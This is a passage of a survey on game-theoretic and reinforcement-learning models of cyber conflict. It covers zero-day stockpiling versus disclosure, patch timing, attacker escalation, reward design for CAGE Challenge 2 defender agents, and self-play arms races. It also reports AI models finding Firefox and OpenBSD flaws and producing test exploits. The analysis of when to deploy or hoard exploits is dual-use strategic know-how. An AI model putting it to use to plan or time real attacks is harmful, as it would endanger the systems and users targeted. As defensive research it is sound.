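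The missing losses are easy to add. Suppose the attacker loses 4 on discovery and half of all uses lead to discovery, so the expected loss per use is 2. With $P = 0.8$ and the original stakes, the best threshold rises from 2 to 3, and the exploit's value falls from 6.60 to 3.62. The assumption that stakes are independent is harder to relax, because if today's stakes help to predict tomorrow's, a threshold on today's stakes may no longer be enough.

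Paulson and Griffin's alternative leaves out the stakes and calculates the best date to deploy the weapon, given how gains and losses change over time. If both stay constant or shrink steadily, it is best to deploy immediately or never. They also simulated gains that rise or fall at random, but those results are difficult to use. In each of 10,000 runs, they picked the date that turned out best over ten steps, which a real attacker couldn't know in advance. Larger swings favoured earlier deployment in one set of runs but made immediate deployment less often optimal in another set based on Stuxnet. Both models are theoretical, and neither includes an opponent who responds.

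### Disclose or stockpile

A state that discovers a software flaw can keep it for an attack or report it to the maker, which will fix it for everyone, including the state's rivals. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* (Moore, Friedman and Procaccia, 2010) models this choice as a game between two states that run the same software. One finds a flaw first and the other may find it later, but neither knows whether it was first.

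If either state discloses the flaw, both get 0. If only one knows about it and keeps it secret, that state gains 1 and the other loses 1. Any flaw that stays secret also lowers each state's payoff by $\delta$, because criminals may find it too. The table gives a state's average payoff when the two are equally skilled and $\delta = 0.2$.

| | Rival stockpiles | Rival discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
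| Stockpile | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Disclose | −0.3 | 0 |

Stockpiling is better whatever the rival does, so both states stockpile and lose 0.2, although both would get 0 if they both disclosed. When $\delta$ exceeds 1/3, a state does better to disclose if its rival stockpiles, and in equilibrium one state discloses while the other stockpiles. If their skills differ enough, the weaker state discloses. Mutual disclosure is an equilibrium only when $\delta = 1$, because otherwise a state whose rival always discloses can gain by keeping its own finds. Moore and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a second game that allows actual attacks.

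The game uses a single number for skill at finding flaws and skill at rediscovering them, so equally skilled states rediscover each other's finds half the time. That is far above the 3–5% in the browser data. If $r$ is a separate probability of rediscovery, two equally skilled states both stockpile in equilibrium as long as

$$\delta \le \frac{1-r}{1+r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ the limit is 1/3, as before. With $r = 0.04$ it rises to 0.92, so a state would keep the flaw secret at almost any level of crime. With $r = 0.8$ it falls to 0.11, so a state should be much more willing to disclose a flaw that its rival is likely to find anyway.

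A state should be even more willing to disclose a flaw if it knows that its rival already has it. When both states hold the same secret, their advantages cancel and each loses $\delta$, so both gain by disclosing. In *EXTRUST*, Reinhold, Kuehn and colleagues (2023) designed a cryptographic system that would let states compare stockpiles and learn only which items match. The system depends on both states describing the same flaw in the same way, and the current format can still give two different flaws the same description.

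Moore and colleagues also assume that the maker fixes a disclosed flaw immediately. Axelrod and Iliev cite a study in which about 30% of published flaws were still unpatched a month later, so during that month disclosure helps attackers as well as defenders.

### Patching in the Cyber Grand Challenge

A defender that writes its own patches faces this timing problem because a rival can compare the old and new versions of a program and work out what the patch fixed. Suppose a defender has 100 machines with a flaw that only it knows. It can patch 70 today but needs another month for the rest, and a rival has a 50% chance of working out the flaw from the patch. There is also a 4% chance that the rival finds the flaw unaided during the month. Patching today leaves about 16 machines, on average, exposed to a rival that knows the flaw. Holding the patch until all 100 machines are ready leaves 4.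 Waiting exposes fewer machines on average if the rival's chance of finding the flaw unaided is below about 18%.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites figures from the security company VulnCheck that fit this concern. Of 884 flaws first known to have been exploited in 2025, attackers had used 29% on or before the day of publication. For the rest, the first evidence of exploitation came after publication. Attackers may have exploited some of these earlier without anyone noticing, so the figures can't show how often publication prompted an attack.

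In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that had to find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. In a research poster, Bao and colleagues present Mayhem, one of the competing systems, as a sign that full autonomy had become possible. Their design has separate tools for detecting attacks, generating exploits, attacking and patching, and a "strategy generator" that decides how to use them.

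In *How Shall We Play a Game?* (2017), Bao and colleagues describe strategy, including when to use a patch, as a bottleneck that people still handled by hand even with automated tools. They apply game theory to help with these decisions. Their model starts from players that can both attack and patch, as contestants in the challenge could, whereas a state in the first game of Moore and colleagues only chooses whether to keep a flaw or disclose it. The challenge is good evidence that machines could produce patches unaided, but much weaker evidence that they could judge when a patch would reveal more than it protected, because a system with better tools can do well in a contest despite poor timing.

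### Choosing exploits and patches on a budget

Teams in such contests also have limited time and computing power. *Adversarial Knapsack and Secondary Effects of Common Information for Cyber Operations* (Goohs, Savin and colleagues, 2024) adds a budget to the choice of exploits and patches. In the standard knapsack problem, a person packs the most valuable set of objects that stays within a weight limit. In this version, the attacker chooses exploits and the defender chooses patches. An exploit succeeds only if the defender hasn't patched the flaw it targets, so each side's best choice depends on the other's.

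For example, suppose the attacker has 10 units to spend and the defender can afford one patch.

| Flaw | Damage | Cost of the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

If the defender patches nothing, the attacker uses B and C, which together do more damage than A, the most severe single flaw. The defender's best response is to patch B. The attacker then switches to A, the defender patches A, and the attacker returns to B and C. In equilibrium, the defender patches A only about 27% of the time and otherwise patches B.

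Goohs and colleagues simulated networks with 100 machines and 70 flaws. They started from random choices and calculated each side's best response in turn, and the responses began to repeat within a few steps. In one example, the best plans found this way guaranteed the attacker at least 40 machines and limited it to 43, so neither side could gain much more by trying to predict the other's plan. However, these limits cover only the plans found in the search, and the researchers examined dozens of networks without sampling systematically.

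They expect public severity scores to encourage this second-guessing, since each side can use the scores to predict what the other will do first. A defender that always patches in order of severity is predictable in the same way as one that always investigates top-priority alerts.

No agent learned to play this game. Each step also has its own budget, and unused units don't carry over. The model therefore helps explain which exploit to use now, but not whether to save one for later.

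### Learned play against a private zero-day

*CyGym* comes closer to a contest over a stockpile between learned agents. In its experiments, both sides trained with a version of the double oracle method on a simulated network of 10 devices, in episodes of 30 steps. The attacker had one exploit that both sides knew about and one zero-day drawn at random from a list. The defender knew the list but found out which zero-day the attacker had only when the attacker used it.

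The learned defender's average payoff against the learned attacker was −32, compared with −73 for random actions, −108 for no defence, and −1,500 for a fixed schedule of scans and full resets. Nearly all of the fixed schedule's loss came from the schedule itself, since it scored about −1,486 even when nobody attacked.

When the number of flaws in the network was fixed, a longer list meant that any particular zero-day worked on fewer devices, and the defender did better. When the number of flaws grew with the list, the attacker did better, even though the defender took more defensive actions. In both versions, telling the defender which zero-day the attacker had was most useful when the list was short.

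The experiments without a zero-day used different rewards for ordinary work, so the difference between their scores and these scores doesn't measure the value of having a zero-day.

It is also unclear whether the attacker learned to hold back its zero-day, because the published results cover payoffs, defensive actions and compromised devices, but not the step at which the attacker used it. The attacker had little reason to wait, since it receives a reward at every step for a compromised device and so gains more by attacking early. It has only one zero-day, which never expires during an episode, and it can't find another. The scripted Yawning Titan attacker can gain zero-days over time, but it doesn't learn. Applying the test for hoarding to an exploit stockpile would require a simulator in which exploits accumulate, expire and vary in usefulness from day to day.

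### Is holding back becoming less worthwhile?

Axelrod and Iliev predicted that more effort spent on finding flaws would reduce persistence, because someone else would be more likely to find the same flaw. Attackers would then use their exploits sooner, and exploits would become cheaper.

Finding flaws has become easier. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026. Axelrod and Iliev had cited just over 400 serious problems in the same browser over three years, although the two counts may not define severity the same way. Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found 271 of the bugs fixed in one Firefox release. In another project, a thousand runs of the model cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a long-standing flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. Fixing an old flaw also makes any secret exploit that depends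 on it useless.

Finding more flaws reduces persistence only if defenders find the ones in the stockpile and the fixes reach the attacker's targets. If $f$ is the yearly chance that someone finds and reports a particular flaw, and $m$ is the chance that a fix then reaches the target within the year, persistence is $1 - fm$. Suppose $f$ rises from 4% to 40%, with stakes from 1 to 6, $w = 0.9$ and $S = 0.5$ as before.

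| Chance of a report, $f$ | Chance that a fix arrives, $m$ | Persistence | Best threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 70% | 0.97 | 4 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.88 | 3 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.72 | 2 |

Slow patching therefore preserves much of the attacker's reason to wait. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is moving from finding flaws to checking reports, writing patches and releasing them. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for two weeks, only 22 of the 112 reports submitted were real vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking that many reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in expert time, which could easily be more than the search itself cost. The problem is worse for open-source projects, where volunteers often do this work in their spare time.

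Better defences could also reduce stealth, which would have the opposite effect on timing. In the last row of the table, if defenders also became better at noticing attacks and $S$ fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the best threshold would rise from 2 back to 3. The attacker would wait longer before using the exploit, even though it would be worth less.

Prices give little support to the prediction so far. In 2024, one broker offered $5–7 million for a way into an iPhone, and Pesoli and colleagues cite reports that prices had risen as phones and browsers became harder to attack. These prices predate the recent AI results and are for complete, reliable attacks, which usually combine several flaws. Anthropic spent about $4,000 to get two crude browser exploits from its model, which worked only in a test environment with some of the browser's protections removed. Cheap discovery may therefore reduce the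 value of individual flaws long before it reduces the value of a finished attack. But an attack that needs four flaws stops working when defenders fix any one of them, so its persistence could fall faster than that of the individual flaws.

None of these figures measures rediscovery directly. Many fixes can coexist with high persistence if defenders and attackers find different flaws, and a bug's age doesn't show that nobody knew about it. A more direct test would be to have several teams independently search the same version of a program and count how many of their confirmed flaws overlap.

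## Escalation: when more effort on one side draws more from the other

An attacker with a working exploit also has to decide how hard to attack, which can depend on how strong the defence is. If a company doubles its security team, some attackers will give up, but others may try harder. *Escalation* means that one side raises its effort, its spending or the severity of its actions because the other side has done so, while both keep the same policies and capabilities. If a side responds with new ones, the contest is an arms race. In CAGE Challenge 2, "escalating" has a different meaning, which is gaining root access.

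In FlipIt, both sides moved more often when the cost of attacking fell. The models below hold costs fixed and describe how an attacker responds to the defence itself.

### Defence that first provokes and then deters

A *contest success function* gives each side's chance of winning for any combination of efforts. Under the gradual-odds rule from the Blotto games, an attacker that spends $a$ against a defender that spends $d$ succeeds with probability $a/(a+d)$. Suppose success is worth 100 to the attacker and each unit of effort costs 1. The attacker's average profit is then

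$$\frac{100a}{a+d} - a.$$

A little more effort raises the attacker's average winnings at a rate of $100d/(a+d)^2$ per unit. The attacker should add effort until this rate falls to 1, the cost of a unit, which happens when $(a+d)^2 = 100d$. Its best reply is therefore

$$a^* = \sqrt{100d} - d,$$

or zero once $d$ reaches 100.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's best reply | Chance that the attack succeeds | Attacker's profit |
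| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

A small effort almost guarantees success against a weak defence, so the attacker gains little by doing more. As the defence improves, the attacker needs more effort to keep its chances high. Beyond 25 units of defence, extra effort improves those chances too little to be worthwhile, so the attacker cuts back.

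Defending harder can be the right choice even when it provokes more effort from the attacker. When the defender's effort rises from 9 to 25, the attacker's rises from 21 to 25, but attacks succeed less often and the attacker's profit almost halves. The number of attacks is therefore a misleading measure of how well the defence is working.

The defender's best level of effort depends on how much it would lose in a breach. If that loss is $L$ and the defender commits to its effort first, the best level is $L^2/400$, up to a maximum of 100. A defender that would lose 100 should choose an effort of 25, which is the level at which the attacker works hardest. One that would lose 200 should choose an effort of 100, which makes the attacker give up.

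If neither side can commit to a spending level, the same defender with 200 at stake ends up spending about 44 and the attacker about 22. Suppose the defender starts at 9. The attacker's best reply is 21, the defender then raises its spending to 44, and the attacker responds with 22. Neither side changes much after that, so escalation in this model is brief. The defender's total cost, including breaches, is 111, compared with 100 if it had committed to full deterrence.

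### The price of deterrence

A similar pattern appears when the attacker chooses how many times to try. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, adapt a model of weapons deployment that analysts at the RAND Corporation posed around 1951. The defender moves first and lowers the chance $s$ that any single attempt succeeds. The attacker knows $s$ and makes $y$ independent attempts at a cost of $c$ each. It gains $G$ if at least one attempt works, so its average profit is

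$$G\left[1-(1-s)^y\right] - cy.$$

The attacker stops trying once $s$ falls to $1-e^{-c/G}$. When the prize is large, this threshold is close to $c/G$, so the attacker gives up roughly when an attempt costs more than it wins on average. Ebel and Mitra call the defender's cost of reaching this threshold the *price of deterrence*. The attacker makes the most attempts at a somewhat higher $s$. That maximum is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the number of attempts that would together cost as much as the prize.

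In one of their examples, the prize and the defender's loss are both 10, and an attempt and a unit of defensive effort each cost 1. An attempt succeeds 75% of the time without defence, and with probability $0.75/(1+z)$ after $z$ units of defence. The table applies their formulas to several levels of defence.

| Defender's effort | Chance per attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of a breach | Defender's total cost |
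| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | 9.3 |
| 1.74 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | 8.6 |
| 2.15 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% | 8.5 |
| 5.00 | 13% | 2.2 | 25% | 7.5 |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | 6.9 |

The second row shows the defender's choice if it assumes a single attempt and ignores the attacker's reply, as in an earlier model by Gordon and Loeb. It would expect a total cost of about 4.5 but incur 8.6, because 1.74 units of defence draw almost as many attempts as possible. The defender's best choice is to spend the full amount needed for deterrence, although this is more than two-thirds of the loss from a breach.

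Deterring an attacker isn't always worth the cost. If each unit of defence were only a tenth as effective, deterrence would cost 69 to prevent a loss of 10, and the defender should spend nothing. Ebel and Mitra show that, for a broad class of defences, the best choice is always full deterrence, no spending or one particular level in between. A small change in the system's initial vulnerability can shift the best choice from one of these to another.

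They compare the rising part of the attacker's response to the Cold War arms race, but in this model neither side acquires a new capability. The result depends on the attacker being able to see how strong the defence is and caring only about average profit. An attacker that underestimates the defence will keep trying. The result also depends on each attempt being independent of the others. In the moving target game of Eghtesad and colleagues, each failed probe made later probes more likely to succeed, so the same defence would deter attackers less well.

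### The adversarial discount

Attackers can also spend money on making a defence less effective, for example by learning how to evade a detection system. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models an attacker and a defender that both invest in AI. If the attacker invests $a$ and the defender $d$, the chance of a breach is

$$q = \frac{q_0 h(a)}{q_0 h(a) + (1-q_0)\left(1+\delta(a)\,d\,s\right)}.$$

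Here $q_0$ is the chance before either side invests, and $s$ measures how much useful information the defender's monitoring provides. The attacker's investment raises $h$, the strength of its attacks, and lowers $\delta$, the effectiveness of the defender's AI. The *adversarial discount* is the share of that effectiveness the defender loses.

This gives the attacker a reason to invest more when the defender does, because there is more defence to undermine. Suppose $q_0$ is 50%, a breach is worth 100 to the attacker, and an AI tool costs 20. The tool doubles the strength of attacks and halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI. The table shows the contribution of the defender's AI, $\delta ds$, before the attacker buys the tool.

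| Defender's AI | Breach chance without the tool | Breach chance with the tool | Does the attacker buy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 67% | No |
| 3 | 20% | 44% | Yes |
| 15 | 6% | 19% | No |

At the middle level of defence, the tool raises the attacker's chance of a breach from 20% to 44%, which is worth more than the tool costs. The defender's investment therefore reduces the chance of a breach only from 50% to 44%. At the highest level, the attacker again does better without the tool.

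Bono suggests that defensive AI may have provoked attackers in this way when adopting AI was expensive. Now that the fixed cost is close to zero, he argues, attackers will use AI whatever the defender does, and the only question is how much they will invest. If the discount is small, the attacker's best reply drops to zero at a moderate level of defence. With a larger discount, the best reply rises and then falls as defence increases. If the discount is very large, both sides end up spending heavily, and the level of defence the defender finds worthwhile doesn't deter the attacker. Bono also gives conditions under which the two sides settle at a single equilibrium wherever they start. If the defence loses effectiveness too quickly as the attacker invests, there may be several equilibria.

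The model also covers organisations with many places to attack, such as email, laptops and cloud services. Suppose a defender divides a fixed capacity for analysing signals equally among ten of these. If a warning in one place doesn't help to detect attacks elsewhere, each place gets a tenth of the full benefit. If warnings are half as useful elsewhere, each gets 55%. If they are equally useful everywhere, each gets the full benefit, however many places there are. Sharing warnings can make complicated attacks across several places unprofitable, but an attacker with a lot to gain may switch to simpler attacks instead of leaving.

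The two models differ mainly in the effect of the attacker's spending. In Ebel and Mitra's model, it buys more attempts but doesn't weaken the defence. In Bono's, it also weakens the defence, which makes deterrence more expensive. The order of moves also matters. Ebel and Mitra's defender commits first, while Bono's attacker and defender keep adjusting to each other. Both results are purely theoretical, and neither study trained agents to play its game.

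### When a Restore pays in CAGE Challenge 2

A trained defender may use more drastic actions because the attack has changed or because its reward favours them. In CAGE Challenge 2, the reward includes a penalty for every compromised machine. The values below come from Bates and colleagues and are consistent with the formula in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026).

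| Event | Points lost |
| --- | --- |
| Attacker has root access to a user machine or an operational host | 0.1 per step |
| Attacker has root access to an enterprise server or the operational server | 1 per step |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server with Impact | 10 each time |
| Defender uses Restore | 1 each time |

The defender incurs no penalty for the attacker's presence on its starting machine, since the defender can never clear it. Using Restore does incur a penalty, because it interrupts the machine's service. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler (2024), in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search*, therefore describe the defender's task as a balance between keeping services running and limiting the damage from attacks.

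Restoring a user machine incurs a penalty of 1 and avoids a penalty of 0.1 per step, so it breaks even after ten steps, or eleven with the discount factor of 0.99 that Bates and colleagues used. If the attacker retakes the machine after four steps, the defender gains 0.4 and loses 1. Restoring an enterprise server breaks even in one step. By this calculation, a defender should largely ignore intrusions on user machines and respond to almost every one on the servers.

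However, the calculation assumes that the attack doesn't spread. Suppose an infected user machine has a 5% chance per step of giving the attacker an enterprise server, and the defender loses 2 points each time this happens, one for a step of attacker control and one for the Restore that recovers the server. Leaving the user machine infected then loses an extra 0.1 points per step on average, so restoring it breaks even after five steps instead of ten. The reward includes these later losses, but the agent has to learn that they began with an infected user machine.

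### Dense and sparse rewards

The standard CAGE reward is *dense*, meaning that many states and actions change the score. A *sparse* reward depends on only one or two outcomes. Bates and colleagues trained MiniCAGE defenders against the B-line attacker on four rewards, with 25 training runs for each reward and 1,000 test episodes of 100 steps. They compared the results using the largest number of machines compromised at any point within each step, rather than the rewards. Counting only at the end of each step would miss machines that the attacker takes and the defender immediately restores.

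The table gives averages. "Safe" means that the attacker is still in the user subnet and no machine is compromised, presumably not counting the one it starts on.

| Training reward | Restores on user machines | Restores on enterprise machines | Restores on the operational server | All Restores | Compromised machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 when safe | 63 | 3 | 0.4 | 66 | 1.29 |
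| +1 when safe, −1 for Impact | 63 | 5 | 7 | 75 | 1.35 |
| −1 for Impact | 7 | 5 | 17 | 29 | 2.77 |
| Standard CAGE reward | 16 | 57 | 12 | 86 | 1.41 |

Defenders trained on the standard reward mostly restored enterprise machines, as the ten-step calculation would suggest. Those trained on the two safety rewards restored user machines instead, which kept the attacker away from the servers. Defenders trained on the first safety reward also used Remove, which has no penalty, about 15 times per episode, compared with three times under the standard reward.

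The defenders in the third row restored machines the least and had the most compromised machines. Their reward changed only when the attacker disrupted the operational server, so they had little reason to respond earlier. A defender trained this way also sees fewer disruptions as it improves, which leaves it less to learn from.

An agent can do well under the standard reward with far fewer than 86 Restores. One entry in the CAGE competition lost only about 17 points per 100-step episode against B-line, so it can't have averaged more than 17 Restores. The competition agents trained in the original simulator, which had bugs that MiniCAGE fixes, but the difference is still large, so much of the restoring in the last row was probably a result of poor learning. The planning method of Hammar and colleagues could provide a better benchmark. It searches for a good action at each step and approaches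 the best possible policy against a fixed attacker as its search time increases. Counting its Restores would show how many the reward justifies.

In Yawning Titan, the action penalties had a more predictable effect. Bates and colleagues compared two dense rewards that both deducted 1 for each compromised node. One also deducted 0.5 for restoring a node, 0.25 for placing a decoy and 0.1 for doing nothing. When the attacker moved first in each step, these penalties cut the average number of restores per episode from 88 to 81 and raised the number of decoys from 12 to 19. But the defenders that did best were trained only to keep every node clean, and they restored a node at every step.

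### What two competition agents did

Average scores can't show whether an agent's response is proportionate to the attack. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the individual actions of two agents from CAGE Challenge 2, Cardiff's winning agent and Mindrake's third-place agent. They ran each agent for 9,000 episodes, against all three scripted attackers and with three episode lengths.

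When neither agent was dealing with a successful attack, Mindrake mostly placed decoys, while Cardiff mostly used Remove. Remove made up about 56% of Cardiff's actions, but it only has an effect on a machine where the attacker has ordinary user access, and just 0.26% of Cardiff's actions were Removes in that situation. Most of the other Removes carried no penalty but used up steps.

Both agents responded to a successful attack on the enterprise subnet by immediately restoring the machine, which Claypoole and colleagues call overkill. The agents usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps. About 65–70% of their Restores were on machines where the attacker had only user access, so Remove would have worked without Restore's penalty.

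Restoring immediately may have been a precaution if an agent couldn't tell how much access the attacker had. Successful exploits gave user access three or four times as often as root access. Suppose a quarter give root access, and a failed Remove leads to one more step of attacker control and then a Restore, for a total penalty of 2 points. Trying Remove first would then lose 0.5 points on average, compared with 1 for restoring immediately. Restoring immediately would still be better if a failed Remove allowed more than 2 further points of damage on average. This is plausible, because a single disruption of the operational server carries a penalty of 10 points.

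The agents used the same action against user and root access, which isn't escalation. They responded to the location of an intrusion but apparently not much to its severity. The scripted attackers didn't escalate either. They used a similar mix of actions against Cardiff's and Mindrake's defences, even though the defences differed.

The attackers also wasted between 40% and 45% of their attempts to gain root access on machines where they already had it, so the defence agents recovered quickly partly because their opponent was weak.

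### Changing a defender's priorities after training

A defender can also respond to an attack more strongly because somebody has added a rule for this after training. Mujtaba and colleagues tested such a rule in a modified version of CAGE 2, with an authentication server, a database server and a front-end server that the ordinary reward ignored. They combined a trained policy with a second policy that favoured actions protecting chosen servers:

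$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{protective}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how often the defender follows the second policy. The adaptive version uses a fixed rule, not a learned one, to set $\alpha$ to 1 whenever the defender sees that an attack has affected one of the chosen servers, and to 0 otherwise.

The table shows results for a defender that prioritised the authentication and database servers, which hold confidential data. Mujtaba and colleagues tested it against one attacker that targeted the three added servers and another that targeted the operational server. The damage measure covers all three added servers and gives extra weight to confidentiality.

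| Defender | Score when the attacker targets the added servers | Damage to those servers | Score when it targets the operational server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained policy only | −588 | 0.61 | −729 |
| Equal mixture | −991 | 0.29 | −804 |
| Protective policy only | −3,648 | 0.27 | −2,964 |
| Adaptive switching | −970 | 0.28 | −731 |
| Retrained with a bonus for protection | −723 | 0.27 | −774 |

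Switching more than halved the damage. It lowered the ordinary score by 382 points against the attacker that triggered it, but by only 2 points against the other. An equal mixture protected about as well but lowered the score by 75 points even when nobody attacked the added servers. Retraining the defender gave the best combination of score and protection against the first attacker, though the defender would need retraining again whenever priorities changed.

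Retraining worked less well in larger networks. With 46 hosts and a goal of protecting all three kinds of added server, the retrained defender chose a suitable protective action in only 6% of steps, compared with 89% in the original network. The adaptive defender still did so in about half of steps, but its ordinary score fell to −11,206, compared with −2,102 for the original policy. The rule does not limit how much of the network's security the defender may give up.

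The rule also reacts late, because the defender switches only after an attack has affected a server. An attacker that knew the rule might disrupt the database server to distract the defender, then attack the operational server. An attacker exploited a similar weakness in Shah and colleagues' alert agent by provoking it into using up its reserve. Mujtaba and colleagues used only scripted attackers, so their results don't show how well the rule would withstand deliberate provocation.

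### A reply to the attacker or a reaction to the reward?

Researchers have to change the attack and the reward separately to find out which one a defender is responding to. The MiniCAGE comparison changed only the reward, so its differences in Restore use can't be evidence of escalation. But Bates and colleagues also changed the order of moves in Yawning Titan while keeping each reward the same. When the attacker moved first, the defenders that were rewarded only for a clean network used all 100 steps to restore nodes. When the defender moved first, another set of agents trained on the same reward averaged 0.6 restores and 99 decoys, because a decoy could now be in place before the attack. This is good evidence that training adapts a defender to its attacker's timing. The attacker attacked in 90% of steps in both cases, however, so this adaptation isn't escalation.

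The two competition agents provide evidence that a single trained agent can adjust to its attacker during use. Both almost always chose Sleep against an attacker that did nothing, and defended actively against the other two attackers. The reward alone doesn't explain the preference for Sleep, because every action except Restore scores zero against an inactive attacker. However, the comparison covers only no attack and a full attack, and the theoretical models' most interesting predictions are about the levels in between.

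A more direct test would train separate defenders against attackers that act in, say, 10%, 30%, 50% and 90% of steps, with the same reward each time. If the defenders restored more often as attacks became more frequent, they might be choosing a stronger response or might just have more intrusions to clear. Comparing their actions in identical situations would show which. Freezing one defender and varying the attack would show how much it adjusts without further training.

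Even that would cover only the defender's half of escalation. An attack script with a fixed level of effort can't respond to changes in the defender's effort, so testing the rise and fall in the attacker's best reply requires an attacker that can learn, either against a fixed defender or while the defender learns too.

One conference talk, OAIC's *AI Escalation in Cyber Scenarios* (2025), describes competing AI agents that, according to its abstract, developed increasingly aggressive strategies and discovered new combinations of attacks. The abstract calls these findings preliminary and gives no numbers or experimental details. The new combinations would be closer to an arms race than to escalation. The growing aggression could be escalation, but the agents might also simply have been learning that aggressive actions work. Comparing them with agents that face an unchanging opponent would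 help distinguish these explanations.

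## Arms races between learning attackers and defenders

In an arms race, both sides develop new policies or capabilities, so researchers studying one in a simulator have to let both the attacker and the defender learn.

When only the defender learns, the attacker follows fixed rules, and what the defender learns in early games stays true in later ones. Suppose the defender finds that watching the mail server stops 90% of attacks. If the attacker is also learning, it will start to avoid the mail server, and the same action might then stop only 10%, so the defender's estimate is now wrong. The attacker has the same problem, because the defender keeps changing too. Researchers call this kind of environment *non-stationary*. The usual guarantees that reinforcement learning will find a good policy assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, so they don't apply here.

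Training both sides together can lead to steady improvement, to cycling, or to the collapse of one side.

| Outcome | Results against the current opponent | Results against earlier opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady improvement | May hardly change, because both sides get better | Newer policies do better than older ones |
| Cycling | Often rise and fall | Newer policies lose to some opponents that older ones beat |
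| Collapse of one side | One side wins almost every game | The losing side's newer policies do no better than its older ones |

A defender that wins half its games throughout training could be improving as fast as its attacker, or both could be repeating the same strategies without improving. Researchers can check by saving policies during training and testing the newest defender against earlier attackers.

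### Two attacks and two defences

Suppose an attacker can use either a stolen password or an unpatched flaw, and a defender only has time to check logins or patch machines, not both. The attack fails only if the defender chose the matching defence.

| | Stolen password | Unpatched flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check logins | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
| Patch machines | Attack succeeds | Attack fails |

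If the defender checks logins, the attacker's best response is to use the flaw. The defender then switches to patching, the attacker to stolen passwords, and the defender back to checking logins. As in rock-paper-scissors, every policy beats one opponent and loses to another. Each switch helps against the current opponent, but neither side ends up better than it started.

Learning algorithms usually change a policy gradually, but this doesn't prevent cycling. Let the attacker use the password with probability $\tfrac12 + u$ and the defender check logins with probability $\tfrac12 + v$. The attack then succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 - 2uv$, and at the equilibrium both $u$ and $v$ are zero. If each side repeatedly takes a small step of size $\eta$ in the direction that most improves its own result, then

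$$u_{t+1} = u_t - 2\eta v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + 2\eta u_t.$$

The defender moves towards the attacker's current choice, while the attacker moves away from the defender's. Each update multiplies $u^2 + v^2$, the squared distance from the equilibrium, by $1 + 4\eta^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the two sides complete a cycle about every 32 updates and end each cycle nearly twice as far from the equilibrium as they started it. This continues until the probabilities reach 0 or 1.

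The average policy over a cycle is much closer to the equilibrium than the latest policy, so one remedy is to train each side against a mixture of its opponent's old and new policies.

### Self-play on a small network

Hammar and Stadler (2020) tried this remedy in *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, which they believed was the first study of self-play in network security. In self-play, both sides start with random policies and learn by playing each other.

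Their network had an attacker's computer, two intermediate machines and a target that held data. Each of the defender's machines had a defence level from 0 to 9 against each of four types of attack, and a detection level on the same scale. In each round, the attacker either scanned a machine or raised its attack level by 1 for one type of attack on one machine. The attacker took the machine once that level exceeded the matching defence level. The defender detected a failed attack with a probability of one-tenth of the machine's detection level. Each round, the defender raised one defence or detection level by 1 without seeing the attacker's actions. The attacker won by taking the target, and the defender won by detecting the attacker.

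The defender can't see every attack, so much of the game is guessing where the opponent will put its next point. If the defender could see each attack, it could match every point of attack with a point of defence, and no machine that started with a defence level of at least 1 would ever fall.

Against opponents that followed a fixed rule, the learned policies settled after about 500 training iterations and were mostly deterministic. Hammar and Stadler then trained both sides together for 10,000 iterations, with five runs for each of three sets of starting levels. When most defence levels started high, the attacker's win rate stabilised after about 1,000 iterations. When all defence levels started low, the win rate oscillated with growing amplitude, as in the two-attack example, even though the agents sometimes trained against a pool of saved opponents. The policies that settled in self-play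 were random rather than deterministic, as equilibrium policies often are.

Hammar and Stadler describe the process as an artificial arms race in which both sides improve. Stable win rates are weak evidence of improvement, and Hammar and Stadler don't report games between late policies and early ones. The network was also tiny. The oscillation is easier to interpret. It shows that training against a pool of old opponents doesn't always prevent instability, even in a game this simple.

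### When a defender forgets old attacks

Cycling can also start because a defender forgets. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) studied programs that classify network traffic to find botnets, which are groups of infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. They expected automation to shorten the arms race from months to hours or even milliseconds, and argued that, if so, researchers should study its *fixed points*, the patterns of attack and defence that the two sides evolve towards.

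In one experiment by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, retraining the classifier once on disguised traffic made later attacks with the same method largely fail under favourable conditions. But this method looked for the smallest change that would fool the classifier. The researchers argue that real attackers can easily change their traffic a great deal, so the defender's advantage is unlikely to last. They hypothesise, but have not shown experimentally, that the race might instead end in "Whitelisting Hell", where the defence drops all traffic outside a few narrow, changing ranges of approved patterns.

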